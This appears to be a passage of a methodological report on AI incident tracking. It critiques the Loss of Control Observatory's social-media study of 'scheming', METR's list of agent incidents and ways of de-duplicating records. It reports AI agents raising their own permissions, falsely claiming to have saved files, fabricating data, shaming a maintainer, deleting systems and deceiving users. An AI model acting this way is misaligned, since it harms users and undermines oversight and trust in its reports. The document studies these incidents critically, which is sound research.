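Auditors, like editors, have only public evidence. In *State v. Smith* they could establish that the tracker's label lacked support, but not whether the lawyer had used AI. Besides "correct" and "wrong", they need a third answer, "cannot tell", and they have to publish how often they give it. If the 200 records included 12 clear errors and another 30 that nobody could settle, the share of wrong records in the sample would be between 6% and 21%, depending on how many of the unsettled records were wrong. Narrowing that range would take new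 evidence, such as a company's usage logs or a later admission, rather than checks on more records.

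## Turning social media posts into checked cases

People who use AI systems often have evidence that journalists and courts never see, such as the full text of a chat or a log of an agent's commands. Some post it within minutes of a failure. A news story may take days, and the EU AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident.

Users also post about failures that are too small or technical for a newspaper. One reported that an agent running on Google's Gemini had edited a configuration file to change its own permissions from "read" to "write". Another asked Claude Opus 4.6 twice whether it had saved some files to disk. It said yes both times, but it had not saved them, and the user lost the data. These cases would help a developer decide how much access to give an agent and how far to rely on its progress reports. Both come from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius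 and Hobbs, 2026), which introduced the Loss of Control Observatory's method.

Social media posts give less background than news reports, and a reader often cannot tell who the poster is, what they had told the AI beforehand, or whether they later found an innocent explanation. In July 2026, for example, a viral Reddit post claimed that a software company had laid off over 90% of its developers because of the model Claude Fable 5. The OECD's monitor, AIM, has an entry whose title states the layoffs as fact, although its summary attributes them to the post.

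### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs define *scheming* as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what an AI system's users or developers want. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert. An agent that openly ignores an instruction can therefore count.

They collected posts from X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 and processed them in four stages:

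1. Collection. They searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word linked to scheming or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search terms ranged from "gaslight" to "wtf" and the skull emoji. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. Pre-screening. A fast, cheap language model rated each post, with instructions to keep it when in doubt. It removed 94.6% of them and left 183,420.
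3. Scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 gave each remaining post a score from 0 to 9 and flagged behaviour that came from experiments, which the researchers left out. That left 895 posts with a score of at least 5.
4. Incident analysis. The researchers merged posts about the same event, mostly by comparing the wording of summaries, and then reviewed the groups with three or more posts. They ended up with 698 incidents.

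The 183,420 posts are those the first model flagged for further review. The study's abstract calls them "transcripts", but many may contain no transcript, since an image can also be a meme.

The score measures how strong the evidence is, and not how much harm the AI did, which the model rates separately.

| Score | What the post has to contain | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Nothing relevant, or an ordinary error, joke, jailbreak or misuse | Not counted |
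| 2 | A claim without evidence | Not counted |
| 3 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation is at least as likely | Not counted |
| 4 | Evidence of unusual behaviour, but with gaps or plausible innocent explanations | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence that favours a scheming-related explanation, though it may be partial, minor or of doubtful credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
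| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | The same, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

Three-quarters of the incidents have the lowest qualifying score. Requiring a score of at least 6 would have reduced the number of reported incidents from 698 to 182.

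The incident with an 8 concerns matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An AI agent submitted code to the project, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming him. This case is also unusually easy to check because the submitted code and the blog post were public, Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released its system prompt, the standing instructions it was running under. The prompt included no instruction to shame anyone or do anything similar.

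Most of the harm in the collection was minor or reversible. Exceptions included a coding agent that deleted a live system holding two and a half years of student submissions, and another that erased a user's whole D: drive after being told to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor understanding of instructions may explain the more severe cases better than scheming does.

They also found that the AI Incident Database (AIID) had captured only a small fraction of their incidents, which they attribute to its dependence on news. That is probably part of the reason, but the AIID also requires harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, so its editors would have rejected many of the 698 incidents even if someone had submitted them.

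### How far to trust the scores

To test the scoring, the researchers selected 52 posts, some with scheming-related behaviour and some without. Two experts scored each post, and nine language models each scored the full set three times. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements most. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Of the nine models, Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, at 0.77, and was also the most consistent across runs.

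This is decent evidence that the model applies the rubric roughly as the experts do, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a person. Each expert was compared with one other individual, while the model was compared with an average of two, and averaging cancels some individual errors. The model was also chosen as the best of nine on the same 52 posts, so luck may have raised its score. MIT's pilot study of incident classification had a similar design, with eight models and two experts.

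A bigger problem, as with AIM's news filter, is that real cases are rare. Suppose the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one in a thousand of the 183,420 posts. That would add about 183 false cases, a fifth of the 895. A test on 52 posts cannot detect an error rate that low. The prompt tells the model to choose the lower score when uncertain and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, which should help, but the model does not always follow its instructions. The prompt requires a score of 0 for any post without a transcript, yet one of the study's featured cases, about an agent that published malicious software packages, has no transcript. The researchers noticed this and judged the emails in the post to be authentic.

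Pre-screening could also cause the study to miss real incidents. The first model discarded about 3.2 million posts, and if one in 10,000 of those described a real incident, the study missed about 320. The researchers do not report checking a sample of the discarded posts. They also do not report whether Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, is more lenient with posts about Anthropic's other models.

The study's list of software gives Opus 4.6 as the tool for "manual review", so the fourth stage is less manual than it sounds. That review split a group of five posts about Replit into five incidents. Two of the posts concern the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database, two concern a later case in which Replit wiped a codebase, and one is a round-up of failures by several AI agents. The review should have counted two incidents at most. The database deletion happened in July 2025, three months before the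 study period began, but the study counts it twice, in October and December.

### Shared chats and screenshots as evidence

Many chatbots let a user create a public link to a conversation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that these shared chats, unlike screenshots, "cannot be doctored or faked". They are right that the poster cannot rewrite the chatbot's replies, because the AI company's own website displays the conversation, but a shared chat can still mislead readers in several ways.

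A shared conversation can omit instructions that shaped the chatbot's response. Chat services often let users save instructions or let the chatbot remember earlier conversations, and a shared page may not display either. A user could save an instruction to respond to any question about the weather with a threat, then ask about the weather and share the result. Role-play that starts in the shared conversation is easier to detect, but only if the reader opens the link and scrolls back to the beginning.

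A post can also mislead because the user chose which answer to share. Suppose a chatbot gives an alarming answer 2% of the time. A user who regenerates the answer 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The shared page may then show only that answer, and a reader will take it for the chatbot's normal behaviour.

Finally, a link can prove that a chatbot wrote something without proving that it is true. Several of the study's incidents rest partly on what the AI "admitted" when its user confronted it. One coding agent said it had faked data "so you'd stop being angry". Such admissions are weak evidence because a chatbot, unlike a company, loses nothing by admitting fault, and chatbots often agree with whatever the user accuses them of. An agent can also be wrong about the effects of its own actions, as when Replit's agent falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore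 his data. The researchers advise similar caution about a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its output.

Anyone can change the text of a web page with a browser's built-in developer tools and then take a real screenshot of the altered page. Examining the image would not reveal the change. Posters can also crop out the message that prompted the behaviour.

But coding agents mostly run in a terminal or a code editor, where there is often no conversation page to share. Screenshots may therefore be the only evidence of agents taking unauthorised actions, which is what the Observatory most wants to find. The researchers do not report how many of the 698 incidents rest on links and how many on screenshots. They also do not seem to have made full use of the links. According to the prompt, the scoring model receives a post's text and attached images, so its input would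 show that a link existed but would not include the linked conversation.

A reviewer who wants to turn a post into a checked case can do more:

1. Open the link, save a copy, and read the conversation from the start.
2. Ask the poster for the complete log, including standing instructions and the name and version of the product.
3. Look for traces outside the conversation, such as a database log, a code history or an email.
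4. Try to reproduce the behaviour, and record the number of attempts as well as the successes.
5. Look for later posts by the same person and for a reply from the company.

The third step is usually the most valuable. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) describes an agent built with the open-source tool OpenClaw that removed another gym member from a waiting list to get its user a place in a morning class. The user had not asked for this. The gym's booking records would show whether the removal happened, whereas a screenshot might show only the agent's claim that it did.

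These steps take too long to apply to 183,420 posts, but a reviewer could apply them to the 30 incidents that scored 7 or more. Shaffer Shane and colleagues researched the background of some cases and suggest contacting posters when the intended use of the data justifies it.

### What the fivefold rise can show

The study's main finding is that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between its first 32 days and its last 32. The researchers compared this rise with two measures of how much people were posting.

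| Measure | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed pre-screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts mentioning AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The comparison addresses the objection that people were simply posting more about misbehaving AI, which alone would have raised incidents about 1.7-fold. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts and found growth of about 47% a month. When they controlled for the volume of both kinds of post, the estimate fell to roughly 27% a month but remained highly significant, so random fluctuation is not a plausible explanation.

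The comparison does not control for a change in what people use AI for. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 posts about ordinary chatbots describes a real incident, compared with 35 in 1,000 posts about coding agents. In the first month there are 30,000 chatbot posts and 1,000 agent posts, which gives 30 + 35 = 65 incidents. By the last month there are 45,000 chatbot posts and 8,000 agent posts, which gives 45 + 280 = 325. Total posts have grown 1.7-fold and incidents fivefold, almost exactly as in the study. Incidents grew faster because more people used agents, even though neither kind of system became more likely to misbehave.

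Wider use of agents probably explains a good part of the rise. OpenClaw and several more agentic models came out during the study period, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use among the possible causes. To separate its effect from that of worse behaviour, they would need to know how many tasks people gave to agents each month.

News attention is another possible cause. One story, about an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop, accounts for 112 of the 895 qualifying posts. The researchers correctly counted it as one incident. But the story may also have led readers to post about AI failures they had experienced themselves and would otherwise have ignored, and removing duplicates does not correct for those extra reports.

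Users may also have become better at documenting failures. Because the score depends on the evidence, a complaint that would have scored 4 in October could score 5 in March if the user had learned to include the whole conversation. Changes to X could have a similar effect, for example if its search or recommendation system began to favour posts with screenshots. The search terms also include "openclaw" and two related names, "clawdbot" and "moltbot", which could match few posts before OpenClaw's release in November. These names probably added few posts even after that, since most posts that used them would also have contained a general search term such as "AI".

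### The count in summer 2026

The count made news again at the end of August. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. In the 30 days to 7 August it recorded 338, or 11.3 a day, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The total had reached 1,664 by 9 August. (The headline dates all 1,664 to 2026, but the article's text gives no starting date, so the total may include cases from late 2025.)

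Headlines correctly reported that incidents had nearly doubled in a month, but this makes the trend look steeper than it was. Incidents had fallen by about half by June and then recovered. July's rate was 9.9 a day, almost the same as the 10.0 a day in the last 32 days of the original study. The August peak was only about 8% above March's.

People almost certainly gave more work to agents in August than in March, so reported incidents per task may have fallen, perhaps because newer agents behave better or because users no longer bother to post about minor misbehaviour. The Observatory warns that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems in public, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). The article also reports that the share of cases with more serious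 consequences has risen. An increase in users would not explain that by itself, but it might if users are also trusting agents with more important work.

Some of these cautions disappear as the figures spread. The News International's article on the July count also mentions about 700 OpenAI agents that had set up a message board to communicate with one another. OpenAI had disclosed this itself, but a reader could easily mistake it for one of the 300 cases from X. AIM treated press coverage of the original study as an AI incident, as it later did with the July count. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) describes the harms as "realized, not merely potential", but most of the underlying cases had a score of 5, which allows for partial evidence and doubts about credibility.

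Some critics object to the vocabulary. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures the real issues. The article is about agents that escaped from AI companies' test environments, but the objection applies at least as well to "scheming". Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, concludes that the gym case does not involve a rogue AI, which in his view is why people should worry.

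Shaffer Shane and colleagues partly agree. They call the boundary between failing to follow instructions and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred", and say that scheming is hard to establish in any individual case. Shaffer Shane is firmer about whether such behaviours are happening outside laboratories. He told reporters that "there is evidence that they already are".

How much the vocabulary matters depends on how the reader will use the data. A company deciding whether to let an agent delete files needs to know that agents sometimes delete the wrong ones, whatever the cause. Someone who wants to know whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals mainly needs to know the cause, which is rarely clear from a screenshot.

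### METR's list of 44 incidents

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, used no social media posts for its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of AI models, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards, which are its reports on new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post.

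METR grades each case on *overreach*, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and on *deception*, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

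That last observation requires the logs, so nobody could make it from posts on X. METR has complete transcripts of its own tests, including the instructions, so it avoids most of the doubts about screenshots. However, the list relies partly on automation. A language-model agent searched the public documents for cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the severity of each one. METR also notes that public descriptions are often too brief to grade or interpret with confidence.

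The list has its own selection bias. METR chose the most interesting of more than 100 successful cheating attempts in its tests, so the 18 are not a representative sample. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public cases because it published detailed descriptions, so its share does not show that its models misbehave more than those of a company that published nothing. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report.

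METR's collection is therefore better for studying how an agent deceived its user, while the Observatory's covers ordinary use and doesn't depend on a company's willingness to disclose. Companies could combine these advantages by monitoring their own systems, and they would also know how many tasks went well. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a LessWrong post, proposes such monitoring for both internal and customer use. The Observatory wants companies to monitor for serious incidents and disclose them, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026).

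### Other platforms and the share of cases that hold up

X attracts technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so the Observatory probably collects too many reports of coding failures and too few from schools or hospitals. Shaffer Shane and colleagues name Reddit and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as possible additional sources. Problem reports on GitHub often include the software version and the steps to reproduce the problem, and the developers may reply. This provides some of the context and follow-up that posts on X lack. Reddit has longer discussions, in which other users may ask for a missing prompt. App reviews would add reports from less technical users, but they are short and rarely include a transcript.

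A method that works on X may work much worse elsewhere, because its *precision*, the share of the cases it accepts that are real, depends on how common real cases are. Suppose a model accepts 90% of real cases and wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the rest. Among 100,000 posts with 500 real cases, it accepts 450 real cases and about 100 false ones, a precision of 82%. Among 100,000 app reviews with 50 real cases, it accepts 45 real cases and about 100 false ones, a precision of 31%. Precision differs even though the model's error rates are the same, so researchers have to measure precision separately on each platform.

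The Observatory's researchers have not published a precision figure for X. Reviewers could estimate one by randomly selecting 100 of the 516 incidents that scored 5 and investigating each as far as the evidence allows. If they confirmed 80, the 95% confidence interval for precision would be about 71% to 87%, or roughly 370 to 450 of the 516 incidents.

They should also check the early and late months separately. If the share of false cases stayed the same, it would inflate both months' counts by the same proportion, and the rise would still be 4.9-fold. If the share grew from 20% in the first month to 40% in the last, perhaps because more people were faking screenshots for attention, the real increase would be from 52 incidents to about 191, or 3.7-fold.

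## Recognising several reports of the same event

After reviewers reject the false reports, they still have to decide how many events the remaining ones describe. Five articles about Replit's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database describe one incident, but articles about five different lawyers who filed invented citations probably describe five. Many stories are less clear, and an incident database's total depends on how its editors handle them.

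### What counts as one event

The AI Incident Database (AIID) adds a new source to an existing record if it concerns the same underlying event, however late the source appears. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates. The regulator's notice goes into the record of the obstruction. Lawsuits, recalls and apologies normally go there too. An editor who can't tell whether a source belongs to an existing record should keep the report and ask for editorial review.

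The rule is harder to apply when an event has no clear beginning or end. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. An editor could reasonably open one record for the whole scandal or one for each family.

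AI systems also repeat their failures. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports the AI Incident Database received about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. None included a known misidentification, so editors had not entered them as incidents. But if every misidentification became public, editors would not have time to record each one separately. The paper therefore introduced the *variant*, a further incident that closely resembles one already in the database.

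Under the AIID's current guide, a variant has to be a distinct event, not just another report, and it has to share three things with the known incident:

1. the same AI system
2. substantially similar causes
3. substantially similar harms

If nobody knows which system was involved in one of the events, editors should usually link the two records as "related incidents" instead.

McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed numbering variants after a decimal point, so that AIID:23.4 would be variant 4 of incident 23. A count of incident numbers then excludes variants. A chatbot that gives the same dangerous advice to 1,000 people could add one incident to its developer's total, while a rival that fails once in each of five ways adds five. This suits a catalogue of the ways AI can fail, because engineers need to learn about each way only once, but it is a poor basis for comparing how often two products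 fail.

Editors may also open a new incident if recording a report as a variant would hide differences in the people, places or official responses involved. *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, in which ChatGPT generated the false citations in a lawyer's brief, has its own record. Another lawyer's brief with citations invented by ChatGPT would seem to meet all three conditions for a variant of it, but it would also involve a different court and a different penalty. Two editors following the guide could therefore count ten such briefs differently, one as a single incident with nine variants and the other as ten incidents.

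Campaigns can produce overlapping records. A coordinated operation can be one incident if the same people pursue the same aim with the same tools. An event within it can also have its own record if it has a date, victim or consequence that users would want to look up separately. For example, the AIID has one record about Russia's use of AI in disinformation campaigns to weaken Western support for Ukraine, and another about a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, in a Russian disinformation campaign. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to link such records but not to open one for every post or image. A researcher who adds up the incidents may still count some harms twice.

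### Weighing the evidence that two reports match

Statisticians have long had to decide whether two records, such as a census form and a hospital file, concern the same person. In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a method called *probabilistic record linkage*, which compares two records field by field and adds up the evidence. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) treats it as the most widely used method.

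For each field, m is the probability that two records agree if they describe the same event, and u is the probability that they agree if they describe different events. A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's total weight, and one that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is usually negative. Each additional point of weight doubles the odds of a match. A field missing from either record adds nothing, according to *Assessing the accuracy of record linkages with Markov chain based Monte Carlo* (2019). This treatment assumes that gaps are equally common in matching and non-matching pairs.

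Suppose two reports describe a coding agent that deleted a company's files. They name the same system and the same week but different cities.

| Field | Result | Chance if same event | Chance if different events | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Same | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | +3.17 |
| Week | Same | 0.7 | 0.02 | 35 | +5.13 |
| City | Different | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.053 | −4.25 |
| All three | | | | 16.6 | +4.05 |

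This combination of results is about 16.6 times as likely if the two reports describe the same event as if they describe different events. But most pairs of reports describe different events. If there are 1,000 non-matching pairs for every matching one, the prior odds of a match are 1 to 1,000. Multiplying by 16.6 gives odds of about 1 to 60, or a 1.6% chance that the two reports match.

If the cities had also agreed, the city's ratio would have been 0.95/0.05 = 19 instead of 0.053, making the combined ratio about 6,000 to 1 and the chance of a match 86%. A reviewer who is unsure about a pair should therefore look for another specific detail, such as the city or the victim's name, before comparing the general story again.

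Agreement on a rare detail is stronger evidence that two reports describe the same event than agreement on a common one. If 40% of unrelated reports about chatbots name ChatGPT, agreement on ChatGPT adds only log₂(0.9/0.4), or 1.2 points. If one in 1,000 of those reports names an obscure legal tool, agreement on that tool adds 9.8 points.

The usual version of the method assumes that the fields are independent once we know whether the pair matches, but in incident reports they often aren't. Suppose a programmer adds the developer's name as a fourth field, also with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Two reports that name the same system will nearly always name the same developer, so the new field adds almost no information, but the formula would multiply the ratio by 9 again, to about 149, and raise the chance of a match from 1.6% to 13%.

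Fellegi and Sunter's rule uses two cut-offs. It classes pairs with weights above the higher cut-off as matches and those below the lower one as non-matches, and a person reviews the rest. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that the rule is optimal in the sense that, for given rates of false matches and missed matches, no other rule sends fewer pairs to human review on average. The theorem does not specify which error rates to accept. In practice people set the cut-offs by reviewing sample pairs or by measuring the results at different values, and *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls the choice subjective.

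Drug regulators have a similar problem to AI incident databases, because a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same side effect. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* describes two systems based on Fellegi and Sunter's method, one for the global database VigiBase and one for the US Food and Drug Administration. Both require a minimum amount of matching information before treating two reports as duplicates, even if the reports are identical. AI incident databases could use the same safeguard. Two posts that contain only "ChatGPT made up a source" agree in every detail, but they probably come from different users with different problems.

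### How AIM groups its stories

The OECD's monitor, AIM, compares summaries of events instead of separate fields. Software converts each summary into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then measures the *cosine similarity* of two lists a and b:

(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96.

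For each new event, AIM finds the ten existing summaries most similar to it. AIM then uses OpenAI's o3-mini to determine whether the event belongs with any of them, and opens a new entry if it doesn't. This division makes sense because calculating similarity takes little compute, while using a language model to compare each new event with all 19,000 or so existing entries would be slow and expensive.

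The language model's decision matters because very similar summaries can describe different events. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database in July 2025, and Replit later wiped another user's codebase. Summaries of the two events would share most of their content, but the victims and dates differ. The model can distinguish the events if the summaries include those details.

However, the model can't choose an entry outside the ten. If a dozen entries about one teenager's death already exist, they could fill all ten places when a follow-up story about a different teenager arrives. The model would then correctly reject all ten, and AIM would create a duplicate entry. The OECD's methodology gives no error rate for this step.

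AIM's four-day limit on adding articles also splits long-running stories. The OECD states that the limit captures the peak of media coverage and that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Suppose a man dies after long conversations with a chatbot. His family sues two months later, a judge lets the case proceed in the autumn, and the company settles the following year. The AIID would have one record with at least four reports. AIM could have four entries, because each later development comes after the window has closed and its summary is mostly about the court case rather than the death.

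Other projects allow more time. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged groups of posts on X up to 60 days apart if they named the same AI product and the same kind of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", and their texts were similar enough. *Whose Risks Count?*, which combined the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, started with records dated within 45 days of each other. Its method works as follows:

1. Join records that share an AIID number or a link to the same article.
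2. Remove AIM events in which no harm occurred or AI played no part.
3. Collect records with similar wording and nearby dates into clusters.
4. Have a language model divide each cluster into incidents.
5. Compare pairs of groups that the clustering may have separated by mistake. If the model judges a pair to be the same, run the comparison twice more without showing it the earlier answer, and follow the majority.

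The last step is important because even 45 days is short compared with the delay between a harm and its recorded date. For incidents where the researchers knew both the date the harm began and the date in the database, the median gap was 117 days, and a quarter had gaps of at least 485 days. Two databases can therefore date the same event more than a year apart if one uses the day of the harm and the other the day of a news story.

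The process produced 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came only from AIM. AIM had already listed 9,218 incidents in the spring. Duplicates explain only part of the difference between the two AIM figures, because the researchers also removed stories without AI-related harm and moved others into AIID or AIAAIC incidents.

### Matching new reports to AIID records

AIID editors match reports of the same event by hand. Before opening a new record, they are supposed to search for the system, the people and places involved, alternate spellings, case names and distinctive phrases. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could give them a shortlist of possible matches.

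The researchers used a copy of the database from October 2024 with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. Given a report's title and text, the software ranked all the incidents by how well they matched. The researchers compared three kinds of model. BM25 is a standard search method that looks for shared words, and one version adds machine-generated search queries. Cross-encoders are neural networks that process the report and the incident together. Sentence transformers convert each text into an embedding separately and compare the embeddings, much as AIM does. The researchers trained the neural models on three-quarters of the reports and tested every method on 475 others.

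| Method | Right incident in top 3 | Right incident in top 10 | Mean reciprocal rank (top 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.4% | 66.6% | 0.526 |
| BM25 with generated queries | 70.4% | 79.0% | 0.637 |
| Better of two cross-encoders | 66.6% | 83.7% | 0.554 |
| Best of three sentence transformers | 98.2% | 99.0% | 0.963 |

The mean reciprocal rank gives a report 1 point if the right incident comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third, and averages the points. A score of 0.963 implies that the best model put the right incident first for about 94% or 95% of reports. It left the right incident out of the top three for about nine of the 475 reports.

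The text of a report helps a great deal in matching it to an incident. With titles alone, the best model found the right incident in its top three only 77.2% of the time. The length of the text hardly mattered, though short descriptions did slightly better than long ones.

More training data also seemed to help, though less steadily than Russo and colleagues suggest. They sorted the training reports by date and trained on increasingly large portions. The top-three score rose from 92.1% with 571 reports to 95.3% with all 2,855, but fell to 88.3% in between. The 95.3% is also lower than the 98.2% from the main comparison, which used about the same number of training reports.

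These results are impressive for a small model that runs on an ordinary computer. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the software never had to recognise a new one. Suppose that 100 submissions arrive and 40 describe new incidents. The software will still suggest three existing incidents for each of those 40, all of them wrong. If the database automatically attached each report to the top suggestion, it would lose the 40 new incidents. An editor can reject all three suggestions, so the method is much safer as a search tool than as a replacement for the editor.

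The test also used the editors' decisions as the right answers. If editors had wrongly split one event into two records, software that made the same split would be marked correct.

### How one wrong match can spread

Grouping a large collection of reports by matching them in pairs can put unrelated reports into the same incident. Suppose software matches report A with B and B with C, and all three are therefore grouped together. If B is a round-up article that mentions two separate failures, A and C may be unrelated.

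Automated matching can group reports of different events together. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 264,776 reports of AI incidents, mostly from English and Chinese news, and trained a model to judge whether two reports described the same event. When they joined reports through chains of matches in an early experiment, more than 260,000 ended up in a single group.

If false matches were spread at random, an average of only four per report would be enough to link about 98% of the collection into a single group. Real false matches are not random, but chains of them also join unrelated groups.

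Zhang and colleagues therefore adopted a stricter rule, called *complete linkage*. A report may join a group only if the model matches it with every report already in the group. In the example above, A and B could form a group, but C could not join them. The rule produced 54,386 groups, the largest with 151 reports.

In a test on incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, the model classified 96.3% of pairs correctly. This accuracy means very little, because so few of the pairs matched that a program that always answered "different" would have scored about 96.2%. Recall and precision are more useful measures. The model found 82% of the true matches, but only about 51% of the pairs it called matches were correct.

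Complete linkage prevented many of these false matches from joining unrelated groups. But it also split some incidents, and the software produced 476 groups for 351 real incidents, or 36% too many. If the same ratio held for the whole collection, its 54,386 groups would represent about 40,000 incidents. This estimate is rough, because incidents that human editors have selected may be easier or harder to group than ordinary news.

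### What duplicates did to one search

Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for chatbot-related self-harm and found 77 matches for 2025, but only three distinct individual cases, which involved harm to four people. Many of the matches concerned the same deaths or the lawsuits that followed, and others were *composite* stories, which discuss a general pattern instead of a particular case.

A similar search of the AIID returned only 12 records for 2025, but six of them were individual cases, twice as many as in the database that returned far more records. The two searches used somewhat different filters, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a long list of results can come from very few events.

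In the AIID, by contrast, a single record could cover many cases. The 12 records consisted of six individual cases, three safety tests of chatbots and three composites. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many instances of the harm each record described, and the total was between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all came from two of the composites. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The other was an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms, including self-harm.

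The number of AIID incidents matching this search in 2025 could therefore be six, 12 or 100,000, depending on whether one counts individual cases, records or estimated instances. The last figure is also very uncertain, since the upper end of the estimate is 11 times the lower end. A database could make the choice clearer by labelling each record as an individual case, a composite or a test, and storing any estimate of instances in a separate field.

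Removing every duplicate from a large database takes a long time, but a reviewer can estimate the number of duplicates from a sample. Suppose a database has 1,000 records. The reviewer draws 100 at random and searches the database thoroughly for other records of the same events. Eighty have no duplicate, 12 belong to events with two records each, and eight belong to events with four. A record of an event with two records counts as half an event, and a record of an event with four counts as a quarter, so the sample represents 80 + 12/2 + 8/4 = 88 events. The whole database therefore describes about 880 events, and about 12% of its records are surplus. This is less than the 20% of sampled records that have duplicates because one record of each event has to stay.

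### When to merge

A reviewer can make two mistakes when comparing a pair of records. A *missed merge* leaves two records for one event, and a *false merge* puts two events into one record. *Whose Risks Count?* instructs its language model to keep records apart when the match is uncertain, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". A later reviewer can find a duplicate by searching, but a false merge is harder to notice because the single record it leaves may look normal.

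The reviewer can turn this preference into a threshold. Let p be the probability that two records describe the same event, and suppose that a false merge is k times as bad as a missed one. The expected loss is k(1 − p) from merging and p from keeping the records apart, so merging is better only when p is greater than k/(k + 1). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false merge is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and even the pair of reports that agreed on system, week and city, which had an 86% probability of describing the same event, should stay apart until someone finds more evidence.

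The right value of k depends on what people use the database for. An engineer studying the causes of failures can tolerate duplicates but may never learn about an event that somebody wrongly merged into another. A journalist reporting that incidents have risen tenfold has more reason to worry about duplicates. The two mistakes can also cancel out in a total. A database with 50 missed merges and 50 false ones may have the right number of records, though many of them are wrong.

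AIID editors face a similar choice with *entities*, the entries for people, companies, groups and systems that the database's records share. The same company may appear under two spellings, which splits its incidents between two pages. A tool suggests entries with similar names as possible duplicates. The editor chooses which entry to keep, and the software deletes the other, updates every record that used it and redirects its old page.

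Editors cannot undo a merge through the ordinary interface, so Atherton and McGregor warn that "similarity is not identity" and forbid merging based on the similarity score alone. Two spellings of one name may score highly, but so may a parent company and its subsidiary, or two government ministries with the same generic title. Even identical names may refer to different things, as with Replit, which is the name of both a company and its product.

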